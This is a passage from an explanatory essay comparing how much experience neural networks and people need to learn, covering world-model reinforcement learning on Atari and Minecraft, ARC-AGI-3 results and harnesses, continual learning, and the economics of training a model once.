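To produce the same effect with language, Branwen would train a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million varied, carefully chosen words. The training steps would repeatedly grow and shrink. Large steps would push the network out of solutions that rely on memorising, which Branwen calls "catapulting", and small steps would refine the next solution it found. The network might look like a failure for most of its training and know few facts at the end, but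 generalise much better than today's models.

The computing cost would not rule this out. One hundred million words are about 133 million tokens, so a single pass through them with 100 trillion parameters would take:

6 × 10¹⁴ × 1.33 × 10⁸ ≈ 8 × 10²² operations

That is about a seventh of the compute used to train Chinchilla. A thousand passes would take roughly twice as much compute as training the largest Llama 3.1 model. Memory would be a bigger problem, since the parameters alone would fill 200 terabytes at two bytes each.

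The proposal remains speculative. Branwen knows of essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters trained in this way. Strong weight decay worked in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, which fits the proposal, but their networks gained little from further growth. Branwen could answer that the experiments did not use the rising and falling steps, and that average loss rewards memorising and would hide the improvement. That answer makes the proposal harder to refute. Branwen therefore suggests a cheaper test, which trains small networks on arithmetic and measures only how quickly they improve on the hardest problems. If catapulting works, this improvement should follow a steeper scaling curve than under ordinary training, even if the average score is worse at first.

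If large brains learned fast, as the simple version of the size hypothesis implies, the most intelligent animals should grow up quickly. Branwen notes that they tend to have long childhoods instead, and explains that a network of this kind has to take many training steps one after another, however large it is.

### A network that fits in a car

Size may matter more for driving than for language, because the network that steers a car has to run on the car's own computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory. If each parameter takes four bits, the most it could hold is:

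16 billion bytes × 8 ÷ 4 = 32 billion parameters

The real limit is lower because the computer also needs memory for other things. A brain with 100 trillion synapses is more than 3,000 times larger. Leading language models typically run on groups of chips with about 70 times as much memory as the car.

A small network trained on an enormous number of miles resembles the small Llama model. Under the formula, a larger network could cut the text needed to match that model by a factor of 55 to 170, rather than 7 or 8. These factors do not carry over to driving, because the formula was fitted to text. But a developer who cannot enlarge a network might similarly need far more data to reach the same performance, and extra miles might eventually stop helping.

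Comparing a driving network with the whole brain exaggerates the network's disadvantage in size. Much of the brain has little to do with driving. A network can also use the same parameters to detect an edge anywhere in an image, while the brain needs separate connections for each part of the field of view.

The limit also applies only to the network in the car. During training, a company can use networks as large as its data centres can hold, including simulators that generate extra driving practice. It can then train a small network to copy a large one. When Kim and colleagues did this with text, a network with 300 million parameters kept 83% of the improvement of a combination of networks eight times its size. So if a very large network could learn to drive from a few thousand hours on the road, a company could use it to teach the smaller network without collecting billions of miles. The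 car's limited memory may explain why its software is less reliable than a larger network would be, but it explains less well why the companies need so much driving data.

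## Can a network learn from less experience by imagining and replaying it?

When a network learns from text, extra size and computing power only slightly reduce the data it needs. An agent, a program that acts, has another way to use computing power to learn from less experience. It can learn to predict the results of its actions and then practise using those predictions.

Researchers call this model-based reinforcement learning, because the agent learns a world model. Most reinforcement learning is model-free, including nearly all the reinforcement learning used to train language models. A model-free agent learns only from attempts it has made, although it may replay recordings of them many times. It has to try a different action to find out what would happen.

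### How an agent practises inside its own predictions

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3, an agent made of three networks. The world model predicts what each action would lead to, the critic forecasts how much reward will follow, and the actor chooses actions. Training repeats this cycle:

1. The actor plays the real game, and the program stores what it saw, did and scored.
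2. The world model trains on the stored play. It compresses each image into a short description, and learns to predict the next description, the reward and whether the game will end.
3. Starting from a stored moment, the actor tries out actions inside the world model for 16 steps.
4. The critic estimates the reward still to come after the last imagined step, and training makes the more rewarding actions likelier.

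In simplified form, the agent values an imagined path of H steps like this:

value = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᴴ × critic's forecast

Each r is a predicted reward, and γ, which is 0.997 in DreamerV3, makes later rewards count slightly less. For example, one three-step path might earn a point on the first step and end in a position that the critic rates at 2, while another earns its point on the third step and ends in a position rated at 5. Their values are about 3.0 and 5.9, so the actor shifts towards the second path without having played either.

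Imagined sequences have to be short because each prediction builds on the one before. If a world model gets each step right 99% of the time, about 60% of its 50-step sequences will be free of errors, but fewer than 1% of its 500-step sequences will be. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) typically restarted their agent, SimPLe, from a real recorded moment every 50 steps.

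EfficientZero V2 (Wang, Liu et al., 2024) also simulates possible actions before it acts, running 16 short simulations before each move in Atari games. AlphaZero searches in a similar way, but its programmers gave it the rules of chess, whereas EfficientZero V2 has to learn how each game works.

EfficientZero V2 also learns again from old games. A stored game records how the agent played at the time, and early in training it played badly. EfficientZero V2 searches again from stored moments using its latest network, so the same game provides better moves to learn from as the agent improves.

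### From 39 days of play to two hours

Atari video games are the clearest test of these methods because researchers have used the same games for more than a decade. In 2015 DeepMind's DQN, a model-free agent, learned dozens of them from the screen image and the score. It trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of non-stop play at 60 frames a second. Some researchers still allow their agents that many frames, as in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026).

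Kaiser and colleagues cut the allowance to 100,000 actions. Each action lasts four frames, so an agent gets 400,000 frames, a little under two hours of play and 500 times less than DQN had. The resulting test, Atari 100k, covers 26 games and puts them on a common scale:

score = (agent − random play) ÷ (human − random play)

Random play scores 0 and the average human player scores 1. The human players practised under the same limit, according to *DyMoDreamer* (2025), a paper on a newer world-model agent. Two of the strongest agents have no world model, so they learn without imagined experience. One is BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), and the other comes from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

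| Agent | Practises in a world model? | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe, 2019 | Yes | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| DreamerV3, 2023 | Yes | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| BBF, 2023 | No | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2, 2024 | Yes | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| DyMoDreamer, 2025 | Yes | 1.57 | 0.71 |
| Chen and colleagues' agent, 2026 | No | 1.80 | 1.05 |

EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named it as the record holder. The newer agents in the table have lower averages, as does the agent in *Simulus* (2025), which beat the human score on 13 games and had a mean of 1.65.

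The median is a better summary than the mean, because a few very high scores inflate the mean. EfficientZero V2 scored about 14 times the human level on Breakout and 12 times on Demon Attack, and those two games contribute 1.0 of its mean of 2.43.

EfficientZero V2 also falls far short of people in some games. In Private Eye, a detective game spread over many scenes, it scored 99.8, compared with 24.9 for random play and an average of 69,571 for people. It scored zero in Freeway, where a player gets a point only by crossing a busy road, which random movement almost never achieves. Until an agent finds a reward by chance, its world model has no example of one to learn from, so imagining more games doesn't help much. People avoid this problem because they can guess that the goal is to cross the road.

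Atari 100k is also fairly favorable to the agents. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) describes its 26 games as not requiring advanced exploration or memory.

### How much of the gain comes from imagining?

BBF comes close to EfficientZero V2 without a world model, so a world model can't be the only way to learn these games quickly. SimPLe, which does use one, beat the best model-free agents when it first appeared. But after other researchers retuned one of those agents for short training, the two methods were each ahead on 13 games.

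Much of BBF's advantage comes from replay. Researchers measure the amount of replay with the replay ratio, the number of training updates for each action in the real game. DQN made one update for every four actions, a ratio of 0.25, while BBF does best at a ratio of 8. BBF also learns to predict its own internal description of what will come next, which is part of what a world model does, but it doesn't use those predictions to practise.

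Too much replay can hurt performance. When Chen and colleagues raised the replay ratio from 1 to 8 on four games, scores on most of them improved at first and then fell. With heavy reuse, a few parameters grew out of proportion to the rest, and the researchers suspect that the network was temporarily overfitting recent play. Enlarging the network doesn't solve this by itself. When Feigenbaum and colleagues made BBF about five times larger, its typical score dropped from 0.84 to 0.72. Five ordinary-sized copies that pooled their estimates scored 0.96, using about eight times as much computation as one copy. Kim and colleagues had found similar results with text.

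#### Do the world models understand the game?

An agent could play well even if its world model were poor. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, using five agents that learn in imagination, including DreamerV3 but not EfficientZero V2. They trained each agent on Pong, froze its finished world model, and trained a new player from scratch entirely inside it. They then tested the new player on the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21.

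| World model | Original agent | New player trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

In the frozen models, the Pong ball sometimes vanished or reversed direction in mid-flight. The problem also occurs in other games. The researchers repeated the test on all 26 games with four of the agents, and for each agent, the new players did worse than the originals on at least 22 games.

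Lu and colleagues suggest that a world model only has to be right about situations close to the agent's current play, because each round of real play corrects it. The model would then act more as a source of slight variations on recorded games than as a simulator. They tested this by freezing the models partway through training while the original players went on learning. Two of the five agents clearly got worse, which only partly supports the explanation. They trained each agent only once, so the individual scores are rough, but the drop is too large and too consistent to be chance.

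Part of the problem is that the models are trained to predict the whole screen, and the ball covers only a few pixels, so a model can draw nearly everything correctly and still get the ball wrong. When the researchers penalised errors around the ball more heavily, new players scored about 6 to 12 points higher in four of the five models, though the best average was still −1. This fits LeCun's complaint that most detail in a video is irrelevant to what a learner needs to know.

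### Learning Minecraft from recordings

Those Atari models had seen two hours of play. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave a much larger one 2,541 hours of Minecraft, an open-ended game in which players gather materials and craft tools. Their agent, Dreamer 4, never touched the real game during training. It learned in three phases:

1. A world model with 2 billion parameters learned to predict the recorded video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions.
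2. The agent learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks, such as mining iron, and to recognise when a task had succeeded.
3. It practised the tasks by reinforcement learning inside the frozen world model, which took it beyond imitation.

The goal was to get a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get one without any practice in the game itself, but it succeeded in only 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long attempts. It reached earlier stages much more often, making a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of attempts and an iron one in 29%. An agent built from a Google model already trained on images and text, and then trained only to imitate the recordings, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of attempts.

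People playing inside this world model completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. However, the new model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and objects in a player's inventory sometimes changed.

The most promising result is that the model can learn largely from video with no record of which buttons the player pressed, which describes most video on the web. Hafner and colleagues trained it on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the actions for only 100 of them. By two standard measures of image accuracy, it got 85% and 100% of the benefit of having every action. With ten hours of actions, it got 53% and 75%. A model given actions only for the game's ordinary landscape also got 76% and 80% of the benefit, by the same measures, in two strange-looking regions it had seen only in video without actions. An agent might therefore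 learn how the world works mostly by watching, and need only a small amount of practice to learn what its own actions do.

Dreamer 4 still learns slowly by human standards. It trained on recordings of 106 days of non-stop play, while its predecessor, DreamerV3, found diamonds without recordings within 100 million actions, or about 58 days of play. Learning from recordings matters more for robots, because a half-trained robot can break things.

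### Does imagined practice count as practice?

Byrnes objects that these methods move practice into the agent's imagination without reducing the amount. Even if AlphaZero had learned the rules of chess from 100 real games and imagined the other 40 million, Byrnes would still regard the 40 million as an essential fact about how it learns, and would compare that number with a person's.

The settings that Wang and colleagues report allow a rough count for EfficientZero V2. It makes one training update for each of its 100,000 real actions. Each update draws 256 stored moments, and a fresh search from each one takes 16 imagined steps:

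100,000 × 256 × 16 ≈ 410 million imagined steps

EfficientZero V2 imagined about 4,100 steps for every real one. In total, it imagined eight times as many steps as the 50 million actions DQN took in the real game. At normal speed, the imagined steps would last more than ten months. SimPLe imagined 15.2 million steps, about 150 for each real one. By Byrnes's way of counting, EfficientZero V2 has not come close to human efficiency on Atari, even in games where it beats people after the same two hours of play.

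Knoche answers that real experience is the scarce resource. A robot wears out, a car can crash and a customer won't sit through a thousand attempts, while extra computing can be bought. Byrnes accepts that this makes the methods useful to engineers. The two disagree about what the methods imply about brains. If people also did thousands of steps of hidden practice for each real step, their learning speed would no longer be evidence that they have a better way of learning.

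#### Replay in the brain

Brains replay experience. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded cells in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, while rats explored and then slept. Cells that had been active together during exploration tended to be active together during sleep. Researchers later found whole routes replayed in order, up to about 20 times faster than the rat had run them, and sometimes in reverse. Replay seems to help learning, since rats learned a maze more slowly when researchers disrupted the bursts of activity in which most replay happens.

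It is much less clear that brains could do enough replay. If a person replayed the day's events for all eight hours of sleep at 20 times normal speed, that would be 160 hours of replay for 16 waking hours, or ten replayed steps for each real one. The true figure must be far lower, because replay comes in brief bursts with gaps between them. EfficientZero V2's ratio is 400 times as high as even that ten. Byrnes points out that someone lost in a memory while awake isn't taking in much of their surroundings, so the imagined experience partly replaces real experience.

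One reader of Knoche's essay suggested that most human simulation might be unconscious and orders of magnitude faster than real life, which Byrnes finds implausible. The reader's stronger point was that people can simulate in larger steps. EfficientZero V2 simulates one joystick movement at a time, while a person planning a trip can treat "drive to the airport" as a single step. Ten such steps could take a plan further than thousands of joystick movements. This would help explain how people practise so much, but it would leave unexplained how they learn which large steps are useful and what each one leads to. On the evidence so far, replay probably accounts for some of human learning speed, but not most of it.

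### Why language models seldom train this way

Developers of language models have had little need for imagined practice because they chose tasks where real practice is fast. When a model writes a program, a computer can run it and report the result in seconds. This is faster than asking a large network to predict the result, and it is always accurate. When real practice is slow, developers can sometimes use a faster copy of the environment, such as the stored web pages that DR Tulu 2 searched in training.

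A language model can often predict the results of actions, such as what a command will print or how a customer will respond to a rude email. But the same parameters determine both these predictions and how the model acts, and reinforcement learning changes both at once, so developers can't easily use the predictive ability as a separate, stable simulator. Written reasoning partly gets around this problem, because the model can work through the likely consequences of a plan before committing to it. This improves its current answer but doesn't by itself give it thousands of imagined attempts to learn from.

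The main exceptions simulate people. Google trained AMIE, a medical system, on conversations with simulated patients, and the Chinese company Moonshot used simulated users to produce training examples for its model Kimi K2. Some language models also write the rules of an unfamiliar game as a program and use it to plan, though they do this while playing rather than in training.

By 2026, learned world models had become part of training for driverless cars. Waymo adapted Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes, to produce the camera and laser readings its cars would receive. Tesla trains its software in a simulator learned from its customers' video. World models have changed the training of language models only slightly. Developers have not publicly shown a world model broad enough to cover the work they want language models to do. Such a simulator would help most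 with jobs like negotiating a contract over six months, where nobody can run a thousand real attempts, but it would have to predict how people, companies and courts behave.

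## How quickly do today's trained models learn something new?

People who think the learning gap is overstated often argue that it shouldn't be measured during training, because a new network knows nothing. They say a fairer test would compare how much experience a trained model and a person each need to master something unfamiliar. By that measure, trained models can be very quick. A language model can often use a company's programming interface correctly after seeing one worked example, even if the interface wasn't in its training data.

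### Learning from one example

Suppose a user invents a notation in which "L/b3" means three blue boxes on the left. Given this one example, a model can answer "R/r2" when asked for two red boxes on the right. This is in-context learning, which changes none of the model's parameters. The example changes only the input and the numbers the network calculates from it.

Most of the work happens in the attention layers, which let a network use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. At each position the network calculates how well every earlier token matches what it needs there, and gives each token a share of influence:

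share of influence ∝ e^(match)

If one token out of ten has a match of 4 and the other nine have a match of 0, the first gets e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + 9), or about 86%, of the influence. When the model writes the colour in the new notation, attention can pick out the "b" and the word "blue" from the example. Later layers can then combine the two into a rule, such as "use the first letter of the colour".

Many other rules fit a single example equally well; for instance, the "b" might stand for every colour except green. The model picks the sensible rule because training on many abbreviations has strongly biased it toward the ways people make them.

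The model can use what it learned from an example only while the example stays in the input. In a new conversation the user has to explain the notation again, and the model will learn it no faster the hundredth time. Byrnes's physics student can read one good explanation and use the idea from then on, which a model cannot do with in-context learning.

An invented abbreviation is also an easy test because it resembles many real ones. A harder test would give the model something unlike its training data, leave out the instructions, and count every attempt.

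### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this. It is a set of 135 small games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to measure intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The foundation describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal.

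The designers of ARC-AGI-3 allowed only knowledge they expected every player to have, such as that objects persist, can collide and may chase one another. They left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures such as keys and flowers. Dubey and colleagues had found that people rely heavily on clues like these in an ordinary video game, and ARC-AGI-3 removes many of them for people and models alike. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic idea, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

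The score depends on the number of actions, including those spent on exploring:

level score = (human baseline ÷ model's actions)²

If a person takes 10 actions on a level and the model takes 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%. If the model takes 20, it scores 25%. The score for a level can't exceed 115%. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels the last counts five times as much as the first.

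To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. It would have stopped the model in the example after 50 actions, and the model would have scored nothing. A very low score means that a model failed to finish most levels, not that it finished them slowly.

Higher scores are harder to interpret because they combine success with efficiency. A model could score 7.8% by finishing every level with 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline, or by matching the baseline on a small share of the levels and failing the rest.

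The test doesn't count reasoning as an action, however long it takes. It measures how much experience with the game a model needs, not how much computing it uses. Knoche would count the same way. Byrnes would object that a model may try out many moves in its written reasoning before it makes one. People also think before they move, but nobody knows how their amount of thinking compares with a model's.

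### Who counts as the human baseline?

Most people would score well below 100%. The foundation first set the baseline at the second-best player on each level, out of about ten members of the public, but later changed it to the median player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives luck as one reason for the change. In at least one game, an unlucky early choice made the lowest possible count unreachable, so one lucky player could set a baseline that others couldn't match through good reasoning alone. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, because a player who did much better than the baseline on every level but one still scored less than 100%. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

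The median covers only the players who finished the level. The foundation recorded 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and 145 of them (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another, so the baseline for that game's last level comes from two people. When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

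OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. That average is a better comparison than 100% for judging whether a model learns as quickly as an ordinary person, because 100% is closer to the standard of someone who is good at this kind of game.

Other features of the testing affected the baseline in both directions. Participants earned $5 for each game they completed and nothing for using fewer actions, so some probably used more than they needed. But they also played about nine games in a session and may have got better at unfamiliar games along the way, whereas a model starts each game with no memory of the others.

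### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score among leading models, at 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

In September GPT-6 Astra, also from OpenAI, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions.

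The foundation released the results of its yearly competition on 4 December, along with new scores for the leading models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using its provider's features. With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%. The table combines these scores with those in *Results*, ARC Prize's running list. All the scores come from 55 games that the foundation keeps private except when it tests models.

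| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's own features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.5% | No score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | No score on these games |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | No score |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses and that TNW's earlier coverage had made the same mistake. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large gain.

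In a run with OpenAI's features that scored 98.6%, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The best models generally played a game about as efficiently as people once they had figured out how it worked. The foundation had expected people to stay more efficient even after models could finish the games, since a model might need far more exploration to do so.

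Smaller and cheaper models are still far behind, including some that do well on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier test. There, the player sees a few solved examples of a puzzle and has to apply the same rule to a new one. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. So a model can be good at finding the rule behind examples chosen for it but poor at deciding what to try, which is a large part of learning from experience.

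### What the harness changes

OpenAI looked into the causes after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July. The foundation's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and the short notes it had written beside them, but not the thinking that had led to them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record held at most:

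175,000 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 42 grids

People take about 50 actions to complete one level of a public game, so a model playing that level could lose access to its first moves before it finished.

OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises the older part of the record and continues from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote a sixth as much. The model's parameters were the same in both tests.

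The harness affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. With the provider's features and reasoning set to "none", the model scored 96.7%, compared with 62.7% with the standard harness and the highest reasoning setting. If "none" switches off private reasoning, keeping that reasoning can't explain the result, and most of the gain must come from a better record of what had happened in the game.

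#### Writing the rules down as a program

Some harnesses also provide a method of working. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe one called Schema, which has the model play like a physicist:

1. The model decides which groups of cells are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes a program that predicts what each action will do.
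3. It checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and corrects it.
4. It uses the program to plan its next moves.

The program is a small world model, written in code after a few dozen actions instead of trained on hours of play. EMPA, which matched people on simple video games, used a similar cycle. Its designers supplied the language for describing possible rules, whereas here the language model chooses how to describe them.

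With Schema, two Claude models together scored 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35%. These scores are somewhat inflated, partly because the public games are easier than the private ones. Also, whenever the first attempt at a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues had another model, or Sol at a higher setting, play it again and kept the better score, while the human players had only one attempt.

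The best models now do something similar without being told to. GPT-6 Astra developed a shorthand in the notes it carried from move to move, covering the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the steps of a plan. When researchers let it run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze game, added others for fighting guards and predicting patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against what it saw.

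### What does each score say about the model?

The foundation deliberately chose a bare harness because engineers can put a lot of their own insight into the software around a model, and the foundation wants to measure the model's intelligence. Its early tests supported this concern. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness using three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game but left it at 0% on another, because the harness had supplied a strategy that suited some games rather than a general ability to learn.

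Kept reasoning and compaction are different, because they contain no hints about the games. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in its programming agent, Codex. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted this point. He considers general settings fair if nobody developed them for the test, every customer can use them, and testers state the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score.

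The higher score is more relevant for a comparison with human learning, because a person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard harness imposes a handicap like making that person forget their thoughts after each move, so it tests how well a model writes notes for itself as well as how well it learns. Note-writing is still worth measuring, because a model that works on something for weeks will eventually fill any input and then depend on its notes.

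The best trained models needed less experience than a typical successful human player in games new to both. This is strong evidence against the premise that networks remain slow to learn everything even after scaling and further training. In the spring, models trained in broadly the same way could barely play, so the ability is recent and developed quickly.

This learning is still narrow. The games are silent grids with fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. The foundation says such games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it declined to call Astra generally intelligent. By contrast, learning to handle a robot arm or judge a client's mood involves noisy evidence and lessons that are hard to put into words or code.

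Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The foundation found signs of this with its earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number-to-colour code for ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. A developer could generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train on those. The private games are designed to differ from the public ones, which limits the benefit, but we can't tell from a score alone how much relevant practice a model has had. If such practice mattered a lot, the models would resemble DeepMind's AdA, which adapts within minutes, but only in worlds like the one it trained in.

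A smaller qualification is that Astra cost more per game than the foundation's human players. Its best run cost $18,817, an average of about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid the players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

A large model isn't essential, however. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access, using a freely available language model that Frieder had compressed. As it played, each agent saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code to files, which it could consult when earlier input was no longer available. The entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, but this isn't directly comparable with the leading models' scores because entrants may design their software for these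 games. On the final, hidden games, its highest-scoring rival got 72.56%.

### Learning that lasts

A model that finishes one ARC-AGI-3 game starts the next without anything it learned from the first. This matters little in the test, because the games are designed to have little in common. But people expect an employee to be much better at a job after six months than in the first week, because of what they learned in between. Lasting learning from experience after training is called continual learning. In-context learning lets a model learn from experience only while that experience is in its input.

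Patel argued in a 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, that this limits what models can do at work more than any lack of raw intelligence. He had spent about a hundred hours trying to use language models to help produce his podcast, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips to publish, and rated their work five out of ten. A human assistant might start no better, but would notice which clips did well, learn Patel's taste and improve. The models did not improve in this way, and he could only rewrite their instructions.

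Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom plays once and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student tries to play from the notes. No student will ever play well, however good the notes become. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn office work on the job as easily as a person does.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that the comparison underrates what a teacher of language models can do. The notes can run to hundreds of thousands of words, and the student can search files that hold far more. The student can use tools and write new ones. The teacher can rewind the student to the same moment as many times as necessary to find out which instructions work. Mowshowitz thought Patel's hundred hours were very little compared with the effort a company could put into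 such a system.

The 2026 games support Mowshowitz's view in cases where a lesson can be written down. Frieder's agents used ordinary files to carry what they had learned from one stretch of input to the next, and Astra turned its discoveries into working programs. According to Faisal, Alexis Fox and co-authors won the competition's first prize for research papers with a method that keeps a record of everything the model has seen and done and lets the model search it with code. Because the record is complete, there is no need to decide in advance what will matter later.

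But notes can also leave out a lot. In the same games, which people usually finish or abandon within half an hour, GPT-6 Astra lost more than a third of its score when it had to rely on the notes it chose to keep. The loss varies widely between later models. Gemini 4 Argon's score fell from 97.5% to 49.8%, but Claude Fable 5.2's fell only from 97.7% to 81.2%. Patel's examples are even harder to capture in notes, because an editor's sense of a good clip comes from hundreds of small judgments that the editor may be unable to explain.

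The amount of experience is a further problem. At Patel's own figure of 2,000 words an hour, someone who works 2,000 hours a year takes in:

2,000 × 2,000 = 4 million words ≈ 5.3 million tokens

That is about 30 times as much as the 175,000 tokens OpenAI allowed in its ARC-AGI-3 experiments, without counting anything the employee sees. The system therefore has to summarise the year or search through it, whereas an employee doesn't have to look up most of what they learned from a year of work.

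#### Putting the lessons into the parameters

Engineers can also change a model's parameters after training. The strongest competition entries on the foundation's earlier puzzles did this through test-time training. The program makes variations of a puzzle's few examples, such as by rotating the grid or swapping colours, and trains the network on these before it answers. This method scored 53.5% on the first ARC test in 2024. In 2025 it helped a 4-billion-parameter model win the ARC-AGI-2 competition with a score of 24%.

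Such training is usually for a single puzzle, after which the program can restore the original parameters. Keeping every change would be much harder, because later training can erase earlier skills. Engineers can reduce this forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones, but then each update takes more computation. People can learn a colleague's preferences without having to practice arithmetic again to avoid forgetting it.

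Training a model separately for each customer would also require separate parameters for each one. A model with 5 trillion parameters fills 10 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is too much to store for every user. Developers can instead leave the main network unchanged and train a small set of extra parameters. A set a thousandth the size of the network would fill 10 gigabytes. This solves most of the storage problem, but the network still learns less reliably from a few examples when it is trained on them than when they are placed in its input. A model that keeps changing is also harder to test for safety, since the version in use is no longer the one the developer tested.

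By late 2026, the methods that succeeded on ARC-AGI-3 mostly stored new lessons outside the model's parameters. Frieder did no training on the test games, and OpenAI's two settings change only what the model can read. Lasting changes came mainly with new versions, when developers could train on what they had learned since the last one. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 in September and GPT-6.2 in November, so a lesson could in principle be trained into the parameters within a couple of months.

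A new version of a model is a poor substitute for an employee's memory, because the developer decides what goes into it and may never include one customer's habits. Unlike what an employee learns, though, an update reaches every copy of the model at once. Patel himself expects this sharing to make continual learning far more powerful in machines than in people, if researchers can get it to work. A single model could then learn from millions of jobs at the same time.

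## Does slow learning matter if training is paid for only once?

Every copy of a trained model has the same parameters, so a developer has to teach it a skill only once, however many people use it, whereas a company has to train each of its accountants separately. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses this difference to explain how slow learners can still be profitable. He imagines a person with a learning disability who must read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would pay to train that person, who would die before finishing and could work on only one project at a time. A developer can train a language model on all that code in a single run and spread the cost over billions of uses.

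### When one training run pays for itself

The argument rests on a simple formula:

cost per task = training cost ÷ number of tasks + running cost

Suppose, with invented figures, that a person can learn a routine office task from 100 examples and then charges $50 each time. A network needs 1,000 times as many examples, or 100,000, and each costs $100 to prepare. Leaving out the cost of computing, training comes to $10 million. The trained network costs $10 a task to run. Customers need the task done 2 million times a year, and after a year it has changed so much that the developer has to start again with new examples. The network's cost per task is:

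$10 million ÷ 2 million + $10 = $15

The network's price is less than a third of the person's, even though it needed 1,000 times as many examples to learn the task. If one person can do 1,000 of these tasks a year, the work would take 2,000 people, who would together study 200,000 examples, twice as many as the network.

The same figures show how slowly a network can learn before it stops being worthwhile:

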